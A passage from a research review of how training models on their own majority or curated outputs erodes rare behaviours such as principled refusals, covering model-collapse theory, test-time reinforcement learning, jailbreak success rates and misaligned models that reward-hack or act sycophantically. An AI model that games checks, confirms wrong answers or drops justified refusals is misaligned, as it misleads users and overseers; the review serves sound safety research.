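10% → 5.3% → 2.7% → 1.4%

This loss doesn't depend on the sample size, so collecting more transcripts won't help. It also occurs when refusal starts in the majority. A refusal rate of 70% would fall to 54% and then 37%, whereas a majority vote would have raised it. A curator who kept refusals twice as often as other responses would raise a 10% rate to 18%, then 31%, then 47%.

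Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this kind of loop for users who pick their favourite from several outputs, as when an image generator offers four pictures. Each output x has a reward r(x), and the user picks it with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). With a very large number of candidates, one round of retraining gives

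new probability of x = old probability of x · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r))

In the halving example, exp(r) is half as large for a refusal as for any other response. Choosing among fewer candidates reduces the refusal rate less. In the first round, the rate falls from 10% to 6.0% with four candidates and to 7.0% with two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model repeatedly trains only on the outputs that users choose, its average reward rises to the maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero, so all the probability ends up on the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that users like only slightly less also disappear, though more slowly, because their small disadvantage compounds with each round of training. Outputs tied for the highest reward keep their relative proportions. A refusal would therefore survive indefinitely only if users liked it as much as the best compliant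 answer.

In one test, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier rated as likely aeroplanes. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theorem predicts.

A second test, closer to consensus training, used the classifier's confidence in its most likely class as the reward. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the proportions of the ten classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. A filter for agreement could similarly make refusals rarer if it counts differing refusals as separate answers.

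The theorem assumes the curators' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model and adds "preference drift" to the risks. Reviewers who rarely see refusals might come to regard them as malfunctions, which would strengthen the selection against refusals.

### Keeping the original data

In the loops described so far, each generation's output replaces all earlier data, but in practice developers usually keep the data they already have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two policies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of children's stories, generated a new collection of the same size from each model, and either replaced the old data with the new stories or added the new stories to it. The error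 on held-out stories rose with each generation when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. This held for every model size and both sampling temperatures they tested.

Accumulated datasets are larger, which could have explained the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let a purely synthetic dataset grow at the same pace. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

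They explain the result with linear regression, where each model's predictions plus some random noise become the next model's training labels. If data are replaced, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the pool. Its noise enters the squared error with a weight of 1/i², and the total is

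1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. However long the loop runs, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

The same reasoning applies to a refusal rate. Suppose the original 1,000 transcripts contain 100 refusals, and each round adds 1,000 transcripts from a model that copies the whole pool. The original refusals stay in the pool, and each new batch moves the pool's refusal rate less than the one before. The rate typically settles within about 0.8 percentage points of 10%.

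Some later disputes are about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round of accumulating data and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse, because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Similarly, Gilestro cites theoretical work in which any fixed share of synthetic data stops larger training sets from closing the gap to real data, though such a gap can last even if the error stays bounded.

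Other disputes depend on what happens to the old data. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) added fresh human-written text at every stage and still saw language models degrade, although not reliably with fewer than six stages. By the last stage, only about 15% of the training data was human-written. But they also regenerated all the older text with the newest model rather than keeping the originals, so their finding doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result.

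A stable average error does not guarantee that a model keeps rare behaviours. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the error rose much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

### Original data against selection

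Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test filtering, and filtering changes how much protection the original data give. Take the curator who keeps refusals half as often as other outputs, and suppose that each round's training data are 20% original transcripts, in which the refusal rate is 10%, and 80% curated output from the latest model. If the model's rate is p, the next rate is

0.2 · 10% + 0.8 · p / (2 − p)

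where p/(2 − p) is the refusal rate after curation. Starting from 10%, the rate goes to 6.2%, 4.6% and 3.9%, and settles near 3.4% instead of falling to zero. The original transcripts alone guarantee 2%, and refusals that pass the curator supply the rest. With 10% original data the rate would settle near 1.8%, and with 50% near 6.7%. Mixing in original data prevents extinction here, but the successor still loses about two thirds of its refusals.

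Without selection, a much smaller contribution is enough. Borkar proves that any steady outside source, however small, keeps the long-run average at the original distribution, although individual generations fluctuate around it. Gilestro finds that the number of real samples per round determines how much diversity survives, almost regardless of their share of the training data. One real sample per round preserves about two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve about 95%.

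A rare behaviour needs far more than ten real samples per round, because it has to appear among them. A behaviour with rate p needs about 1/p samples per round to have even a 63% chance of appearing. For a refusal found in one transcript out of a thousand, that would be about 1,000 original transcripts at every round. Choosing the samples by topic makes them more effective. In Gilestro's simulations, real data about a single topic preserved around half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7%.

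Once curators disfavour a behaviour, the share of original transcripts in the training set matters again. In a training set of 1,000, the 200 original transcripts hold the refusal rate at 3.4%. In a training set of 100,000, the same 200 would hold it at only 0.04%, so few users would ever see a refusal. Similarly, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that when some of the curators for image models were hostile, a limited amount of real data failed to undo their influence.

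Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model can move from the original distribution when original data stay in the training mix. If users choose among K candidates, the proof requires that less than 1/K of the training data be curated. With the usual four pictures, that means less than 25%, so the proof doesn't cover the example with 80% curated output. The 2% floor follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on this condition.

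Accumulating data slows the decline in the refusal rate but does not stop it at any fixed level, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the pool. With the same curator and batches of equal size, the rate falls from 10% to 3.7% after nine rounds and to 1.2% after 99. Under replacement, it would fall to 0.02% after nine rounds.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove a related result for data that follow a bell curve. Their motivating example is a hospital that keeps only the synthetic patient records most similar to those of its own patients, and so discards realistic records of patients it seldom sees. In their model, each round keeps a fixed fraction of samples around a target and adds them to the pool.

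Without the filter, a pool that grows by 200 samples per round keeps, on average, about 99% of its original variance indefinitely, according to an earlier theorem that Qiao and colleagues restate. With the filter, the variance falls to zero even though the original data stay in the pool. The average moves to the target, and after t rounds the variance is at most of the order of t^(−ψ), where ψ is a positive constant that depends on the filter. The decline is a power of t because each batch changes the pool by only about 1/t.

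A developer would face this problem when filtering transcripts by their similarity to a reference set of good work that happened to contain no refusals. Qiao and colleagues prove that variety shrinks around the target, assuming that outputs follow a single bell curve and the process starts close enough to the target. Their proof doesn't directly cover a separate cluster of rare outputs such as refusals, but the arithmetic for the halving curator suggests that such a cluster would decline in a similar way.

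### When the collapse results do not apply

The extinction results require a closed loop in which each generation trains only on the last one's output. That condition fails if there is a steady supply of relevant original data or if a curator favours the behaviour. Riis finds that unfiltered reuse flattens text, while publication rules that reward quality, correctness or novelty can preserve structure that reuse would otherwise erase. Rewarding correctness would help preserve a refusal only if reviewers recognised refusal as the correct response.

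The theorems also describe what happens after arbitrarily many rounds of training. Selection can remove most of a minority behaviour in three or four rounds, but drift can do this only to behaviours that were almost absent from the original data.

Another assumption in these models is that a behaviour missing from the training data will be missing from the successor. This is reasonable for a table of word frequencies but doubtful for a large language model, because developers usually start a successor from weights that already encode a great deal, including ways of refusing that are absent from the latest transcripts. A refusal that counts as extinct in the Wright-Fisher model may therefore only be suppressed in the network.

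Finally, like the majority map, these models don't account for how a network applies what it learns from one case to others. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which successive networks trained on generated data settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. The networks are linear, so the result is little direct evidence about language models. But a successor that still refuses to falsify invoices might also decline to change the inspection dates, even if no transcript about inspections remained in its training data.

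## Experiments on training with majority answers

Mathematics and science questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a minority answer was right. Several teams have trained models on majority answers while withholding the answer key, then used the key to see what the models gained and lost.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known of these methods, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the questions in a test without showing it the answers. As Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *TTRL*, training on a question works like this:

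1. The model writes 64 responses to the question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

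The next vote on the same question uses the updated model, so the label can change during training. Zuo and colleagues made from 10 passes through the largest set of questions to 80 through the smallest.

The experiments tested the method on problems from two American school competitions (AIME 2024 and the easier AMC), on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training.

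| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics were large and carried over to test sets that the model had not trained on, but they were smaller on hard problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest.

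The trained models also became more accurate than the original models' majority answers. On AMC, single responses from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat those answers by over 20 percentage points. If training only moved responses to each question towards the original majority answer, as the majority map assumes, single responses could at best have matched the accuracy of those answers.

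Zuo and colleagues give part of the explanation. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. This happened because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose that 3 of 20 responses give the same wrong answer, 1 gives the right answer, and the other 16 give various other wrong answers. The majority answer is wrong, but those 16 responses still correctly get a reward of zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

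The one correct response in this example also gets a zero. Whenever the label is wrong, every correct response to that question gets the wrong reward, so training can work against every correct minority answer even when reward accuracy is 92%.

### Using dissent as a negative example

TTRL rewards answers that match the majority vote. Self-consistency preference optimisation, from Prasad and colleagues, uses the same kind of vote to build preference pairs. Samanta and colleagues describe it as sampling responses independently, taking a single vote, and training the model to prefer the majority's responses. They treat both methods as special cases of their own, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, which adds debate before the vote.

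In that method, three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The majority answer from the second round becomes the label. Besides imitation, rewards and preference pairs, Samanta and colleagues tried KTO, a variant that doesn't need pairs. It separately raises the probability of each supporting response and lowers that of each dissenting one, which helps when dissent is rare.

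Samanta and colleagues trained four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from each dataset and tested them on 500 others. After preference training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's post-debate majority was right on 59.7% of competition problems, up from 32.8%. The best variant for the Phi-4B model raised the figure only from 44.4% to 49.9%. Models also improved on kinds of question they had not trained on, by up to 16.3 percentage points on GPQA. During training, the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens, which could have exaggerated the gains by favouring short answers, but the improvement persisted when they tested the models without that limit.

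When the Llama model only imitated majority responses, the accuracy of its single answers to grade-school problems fell from 57.9% to 42.1%. When it also trained against dissenting responses, accuracy rose to 77.4%. Dissenting responses to mathematics problems seem to be useful negative examples, presumably because most of them are wrong. If dissenters were right about a quarter of the time, as in the debates that *Minority Sentinel* examined, the method would penalize one correct response for every three incorrect ones. Accuracy could still rise at that rate, so the gains don't show that training avoided penalizing correct dissent.

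### Collapse into a single answer

Long training on majority answers can undo early gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes runs in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on one of three problem sets and tested on other competition problems. At its peak, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy with every training set, and with two of them it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

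On the third set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Just as accuracy fell, the average reward jumped, which means the responses suddenly agreed far more often. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. A similar collapse occurred on a set where training had gone well, after the model had been through the set more than twice.

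This is close to the extreme case that Zhang and colleagues mention, in which a model earns full reward by answering "0" to every problem.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority rewards. The model improved at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a sugar solution of a given strength needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the sampled responses agreed, so all of them earned the full reward.

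In these two responses, training had suppressed the correct final answer, but the reasoning still contained it. The vote had counted only the final answers. Training could suppress a refusal in the same way, so that a model still notes in its reasoning that the new inspection dates are false but changes them anyway.

Whether training collapses depends partly on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved and remained stable under majority rewards. To try to make a small Llama model trainable in the same way, they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on 43,500 problems with full reasoning written out. Training on majority answers then worked, but it failed when they used the same problems with only the final solutions.

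A developer can also stop training before the collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends checking the model regularly on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the version that scores best.

### Correct answers that disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for losses that, unlike a collapse, may not show up in average accuracy. They ran TTRL on three small models and tracked each problem separately. They counted a problem as degraded if the model was right at least half the time early in training and ended more than 20 percentage points lower, and as learned if the model's accuracy on it rose from under 15% to at least 50%.

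Across the three models and two problem sets, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned. The model solved another 44.5% reliably throughout, so for those problems training mostly made it more consistent. The amount of damage varied enormously between models on MATH-500:

| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

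Qwen3-4B already solved most of the problems reliably, so the vote usually reinforced correct answers and the model lost little. The Llama model got worse on hardly any AIME 2025 problems because it had almost no correct answers to lose. The worst losses came on problems that were moderately difficult for the model, where it could often find the right answer but also had a plausible wrong one.

Lin and colleagues describe a short early period, which they call the correct-answer extinction window, when the right answer can still win the vote. They found that problems that degraded rarely recovered. On MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the Llama model's samples while the winning answer was still changing often, and 3.3% once it had settled.

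The Llama figures warrant some caution because they appear to conflict. Weighting the reported change in each group of problems by the group's size implies that average accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points, but the paper's main results show it rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. The per-problem analysis compares the first few checkpoints with the last few, so accuracy may have risen early and then fallen, with the main results recording the peak. Zuo and colleagues reached 61.6% with the same model on the same problems, which suggests that Lin and colleagues' run went unusually badly.

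The degraded problems are also hard to explain with the majority map. The right answer started with at least half of the samples on these problems, so it should have won most votes and become more common. According to Lin and colleagues, a popular wrong answer wins a few early votes and becomes more common with each win. With 64 votes, this requires the two answers to be almost equally common. Training on other problems might also have pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

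Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, needs no answer key. It watches how often each problem's majority answer changes and adjusts training in three ways:

- While the winner keeps changing, it reduces the rewards for that problem.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any losing answer that has at least a quarter of the samples.
- If a contested problem later settles on one answer, it skips most of the updates for that problem.

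On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems with a notable decline (including some that started below 50%) from 60.2% to 28.0% for the Llama model and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy over four test sets improved less, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen. TTRL-Guard protects existing knowledge much better than it helps a model learn, since the share of learned problems on MATH-500 was still only 0.8% for Llama and 1.0% for Qwen.

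The method rewards minority answers whether they are right or wrong, and increasing this reward too far lowered accuracy. Lin and colleagues also report that the best settings differ between datasets, and that the method helps most when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%.

*CoRE* (2026) replaces the plain vote with one that can favour a smaller group of responses if they are coherent and confident. Across 42 combinations of model and test, it raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Its advantage reached 7.5 points where the vote was uncertain, but it can fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check, which can correct a popular wrong answer before training increases its share of the vote.

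### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The best explanation so far of why training on such votes works at all is the cancellation of errors across a batch that Wilson and colleagues found. They also give a formula for how far the errors turn an update away from the direction that correct labels would have produced. If the errors and the correct updates are of similar size, it becomes

R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ)

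R is the size of the sideways part of the update relative to the correct update, so smaller is better. ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, and B is the number of problems in a batch. ρₑ measures how similar the errors are between problems, and ρ measures how similar the correct updates are. For both, 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

Before training, Qwen3-4B had a ρ of about 0.022 on problems where its majority answer was right. The similarity between errors, ρₑ, was at most 0.0004, no higher than random rewards would give. If ρₑ is zero and 30% of labels are wrong, R is 0.51 for a batch of 8 problems and 0.21 for a batch of 256. But if the errors were as similar to each other as the correct updates are, R would not fall below 0.3 at any batch size.

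Wilson and colleagues tested five models and found that, on average, majority labels and correct labels pushed each model in the same direction, within the measurement error. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was right on only 35% of a batch of problems. Even so, the update from majority labels went 98% as far in the correct direction as the update from correct labels, and the two updates differed by 14 degrees.

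These results require errors that differ from one problem to the next, a condition that common misconceptions would violate. They also require large, varied batches, with well over the roughly 40 to 50 problems at which the correct signal begins to dominate, and votes from the current model. When Wilson and colleagues used labels from the original model instead, the labels were nearly as accurate (33% right), but the update went only 63% as far. They also expect errors to build up if training repeats the same problems.

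The failed runs did not meet some of these conditions. Lin and colleagues used batches of 8 problems and made 30 passes through MATH-500. Their worst results came from the small Llama model for which Wilson and colleagues found the weakest signal. Even with correct labels, updates from two halves of that model's 247 problems had a similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for Qwen3-4B on 164 problems. Rahman and colleagues used larger batches of 64 but had only 1,024 problems, so the model had seen each one about 30 times by step 500.

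Repetition cannot explain every collapse. The run on DAPO used 16 problems per step, so its accuracy peaked before the model had seen all 17,398 problems once. Small batches may have caused this collapse, or the errors may have become more alike as the model changed. A tendency to answer 0 causes the same error on every problem, so larger batches would not cancel it out once it begins to spread. Wilson and colleagues' main runs lasted only 26 steps, too short to show whether large batches prevent such a tendency from starting.

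Wilson and colleagues also doubled the batch to 512 problems, but this didn't close the accuracy gap between training on majority labels and training on correct ones, so the gap must have some cause other than errors that larger batches average out.

### Loss of variety

Training on majority answers makes a model give its most common answer more often. On MATH-500, Wilson and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of single responses by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6. Training on correct labels raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Most of the gain from majority labels therefore came from greater consistency, and the model's most common answer became correct on few new problems.

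Training on correct labels also reduces the variety of a model's answers. Over 26 steps of this training, the average share of Qwen3-4B's answers to a problem that matched the most common one rose from 38% to 55%. The majority answer was right on about a third of the problems at both the start and end of training. Reinforcement learning itself therefore causes some of the narrowing, even without majority voting.

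Models still produced rare correct answers after short training. Wilson and colleagues trained models for 10 steps, then drew 64 samples on each of 134 hard problems. Models trained on majority labels got at least one sample right on 86.2% of the problems, compared with 85.5% for models trained on correct labels. In Lin and colleagues' Llama run, by contrast, correct answers nearly vanished from the samples on many problems. Differences in training length and batch size could explain much of this contrast.

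A model's text can vary widely even when its answers do not. The model that collapsed on DAPO wrote highly unpredictable text that all led to one answer. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct labels and, during training, used an AI judge to group the responses by line of reasoning. The Llama model's reasoning was more varied than the Qwen models' reasoning, but the Llama model improved less. Its reasoning was no longer more varied when they counted only responses whose reasoning supported the final answer. An audit that measured only variety in wording could miss the loss of a principled refusal.

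All of these measurements come from questions with one right answer, where losing the other answers does no harm as long as the model keeps the right one. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses questions with several right answers, where rewarding only the most frequent answer conflicts with keeping the others. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, are a more extreme case, because almost every response outside the majority may be acceptable.

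### From wrong answers to lost refusals

A developer who trains a model on doubtful instructions usually has no answer key. Without one, nobody could have counted the degraded problems or known when to stop training before the collapse. The developer would see only that the model's responses agreed more and more, which happens whether the model is losing errors or objections. Khattar and colleagues found that voting can strengthen either refusal or compliance.

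Lucky hits also disappear when there are only two possible responses. In mathematics, most wrong answers still get the right reward when the label is wrong, because they differ from the label. But if a model can only refuse or comply, and most samples wrongly comply with the request to change the inspection dates, every reward is wrong, because compliant responses get a 1 and refusals get a 0.

TTRL-Guard would do little to preserve a refusal that starts out rare. A refusal in 10% of samples practically never wins a vote of 64, so the majority answer would not change and the protection would not trigger. The refusal would also miss the small reward, which requires a quarter of the samples. Only a refusal in close to half of the samples would win often enough to trigger the protection, and a mistaken refusal at the same rate would trigger it just as easily.

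Some refusals rest on facts that someone can check. In Vaid's experiment, a programmer could confirm that the test was faulty, and someone could check the inspector's own log to see when an inspection took place. An outside tool could verify the factual part of an objection much as it checks a calculation. But knowing that the new dates are false doesn't settle whether the agent should refuse outright, ask for an explanation or report the request to someone else. People have to decide that, and a developer who has their decisions for enough cases can train on those decisions instead of on a vote.

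## Experiments on refusals and misbehaviour under consensus training

When a model's responses are unanimous, voting among them provides no training signal, so consensus training acts most directly on requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Several studies have measured how common such requests are. Two others trained models on their own agreed or selected outputs, then measured the effect on harmful compliance and other misbehaviour.

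### How often models disagree with themselves

Much of the disagreement about plainly harmful requests is mild. The four models Larsen tested drew mixed verdicts on 18–28% of requests when results were pooled across four temperatures, and on 13–24% with five tries at temperature 1.0 alone. At temperature 0, where a model should repeat itself exactly, the range was still 5–12%, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and an inconsistent AI judge. Many mixed verdicts also came from partly helpful responses. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed verdicts fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

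Full compliance was rarer. Larsen's experiment had 3,504 combinations of model and request, and 454 of them produced at least one fully compliant response. Larsen calculated the average number of tries a user would need to get such a response from each of the 454, and the median was two, so about half of them must have fully complied in at least half of their samples. A majority vote would tend to strengthen compliance on those combinations, which are roughly one in fifteen of the total, and strengthen refusal on most of the rest.

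Taking more samples mostly reveals rare compliance in models that usually refuse. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a test of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 313 harmful requests. The model complied at least once on 36 requests when sampled five times per request, and on 57 when sampled 25 times. On those 57, it complied in about a third of its responses, so it still usually refused. Adding a basic safety instruction to the prompt cut the number of requests from 57 to 6.

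*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a longer test, with 100 answers to each of 50 requests. Every request got at least one answer that contained none of the listed refusal phrases. This measure overstates the danger, because an answer without those phrases can still be harmless. But if safety training only makes harmful answers improbable, as the paper suggests, then harmful answers are a minority disposition, and consensus training should make them even rarer.

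A vote needs enough samples to reflect what the model usually does. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of how often a model fails on a prompt settled after about 20–50 samples. Test-time reinforcement learning typically bases each vote on 64 samples, so chance should rarely decide the winner unless the vote is close.

### Majority votes on harmful requests

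Khattar and colleagues ran the most direct experiment so far. They applied test-time reinforcement learning to five small instruction-tuned models, using six jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) for every ten competition mathematics problems. Each model generated 64 responses to every prompt, including the jailbreaks, and these served as its votes. Training on the mixture lasted 350 steps, compared with 250 for mathematics alone, so that the models trained on about as many mathematics problems in both cases.

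The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks held out of training. The attack success rate is the percentage of these jailbreaks that drew a harmful response, according to a separate safety model, so lower is safer. The table shows this rate before and after training. In each column, the training and test jailbreaks come from the same collection.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
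|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the model gave harmful responses less than half the time before training, so harmful compliance was the minority disposition. Voting lowered the attack success rate in 11 of these cases, as the majority map predicts, and left it at 1% in the other.

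The three cases in which the model mostly complied before training are more informative about minority refusals, but their results differ. Qwen-1.5B's share of safe responses to the Llama Artifacts requests fell from 18% before training to 6% afterwards. Llama-8B's share barely changed, from 10% to 12%, while Qwen-0.5B's rose from 26% to 100%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that voting reinforces whichever behaviour dominates, but of these three cases, only Qwen-1.5B clearly fits that conclusion.

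Even that case needs some caution, because Khattar and colleagues give one figure per model and condition, without error ranges, and their figures for untrained models vary between experiments. On Llama Artifacts, the untrained Llama-1B starts at 18% in this experiment and at 0% in another. Different test requests might explain this 18-point difference, but it is larger than the 12-point rise from 82% to 94%.

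The researchers also trained the same models on mathematics alone, which helps show what caused the changes. Attack success changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points in 14 of the 15 cases, so training on votes about mathematics had little effect on refusals. The exception was Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%. The table shows a smaller fall for the same model, from 35% to 16%, when the training mixture included WildJailbreak requests, so the votes on harmful requests may not have caused that smaller fall.

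In the other comparison, Qwen-0.5B trained on the mixture but was rewarded on a prompt only when the winning answer was a number. This removed the reward from most votes on jailbreaks, and attack success no longer fell. For that model, the votes on harmful requests do seem to have caused the increase in safety.

The test requests were new to the models, so training must have changed a more general tendency than the response to any one prompt. If it had only strengthened the majority response to each training request, Qwen-0.5B would have kept complying with the kinds of WildJailbreak request it usually answered, but its attack success rate fell from 41% to 3%. Refusals of different requests therefore seem to push a model's shared parameters in a common direction, which in this experiment was mostly towards refusal, whereas mistakes in algebra tend to cancel out.

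### What the extra safety cost

Every model did worse at mathematics after training on the mixture than after training on mathematics alone. Llama-8B solved 6.5% of the problems before training and 14.0% after training on mathematics only. It solved none after training on a mixture that included Llama Artifacts requests. Khattar and colleagues read the responses and found that models reused the same phrases on unrelated problems. Llama-1B often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0.

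A model that has lost the ability to solve problems may also have lost the ability to write harmful instructions, which would lower its attack success rate even if it didn't refuse. This could explain part of the fall for the Llama models. It is a poor explanation for Qwen-1.5B on WildJailbreak, where attack success fell from 36% to 2% while the model's mathematics score rose from 24.0% to 32.3%, compared with 37.7% without harmful requests.

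Khattar and colleagues measured harmful responses and mathematics scores, but not how often the trained models refused harmless requests. The experiment therefore also does not show whether the models refused more selectively, because a model that declined everything unfamiliar would have a low attack success rate too.

### Stock refusals win votes

The way the program counted votes helps explain why refusals did so well. Test-time reinforcement learning compares final answers, but a refusal or a harmful essay has no final answer in the usual sense, so Khattar and colleagues' program used the last token instead. Refusals tend to end with the same few stock phrases, so many of them counted as votes for the same answer, while the votes for harmful responses were split among many different endings.

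This wording effect could account for the strange result for Qwen-0.5B on Llama Artifacts. If 26% of the model's responses were refusals, about 17 of 64 samples would be refusals. If those 17 all ended the same way, they would outvote 47 harmful responses whose endings varied, so refusals could win nearly every vote while making up about a quarter of the samples. Khattar and colleagues offer the wording effect as a general reason why safety grew more than harmfulness, but they do not test it on this case.

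Some preliminary runs used another counting rule, which gave every response without a numerical answer the same blank label, so a refusal and a harmful essay could both match the winner. If shared endings were the whole explanation, this rule should have removed the advantage of refusals. In some runs refusals increased even more, though not consistently across models and types of jailbreak. One possible but untested reason is that harmful instructions often contain numbers, such as numbered steps, which the program might have read as answers.

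Refusals that explain their reasons would probably not have this advantage, because their endings would differ from sample to sample. If compliant agents all ended with the same short confirmation that the task was done, a rule based on the last token would favour compliance instead.

### Harmless requests can weaken refusals

Khattar and colleagues also replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions from a public collection called UltraFeedback. No harmful requests remained in the training data, yet attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models:

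| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama-3B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 3% |

Their explanation is that the models earned rewards for following instructions and became more willing to follow any instruction, including harmful ones. Four of the five models started with attack success below 25%, so they usually refused at first, yet refusals still became less common. The majority map can't produce this result, because it treats each prompt separately and no training prompt involved a vote on whether to refuse.

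This may be the paper's most practical finding for developers. Most commercial training data consists of ordinary tasks, so a team that never votes on doubtful instructions could still reduce refusals by voting on everything else. However, the experiment doesn't show that agreement caused the drop in refusals. The votes used the last token of each open-ended answer as its label, which is nearly arbitrary, so the rewards had little to do with what the responses agreed on. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, with no voting, can also weaken refusals.

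The paper's remaining experiments show that an attacker who controls some of the prompts can make this kind of training increase harmful compliance, and that ignoring non-numerical winners does not reliably prevent it.

### Training misbehaving models to agree with themselves

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied a wider range of misbehaviour in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, producing 108 misaligned models. They then had each model answer new prompts, used a consistency method to turn the answers into training data, and fine-tuned the model on that data. They compared the rate of misbehaviour before and after this second fine-tuning.

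The models had one of four problems:

- **Reward hacking.** The model games the check, for instance by writing code that only handles the test cases or by choosing the most lenient grader.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Sycophancy.** The model trained on about 20 arithmetic examples in which it confirmed a user's correct answer, and it went on to confirm wrong ones.
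- **Spurious correlation.** The model treats the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the customer was happy.

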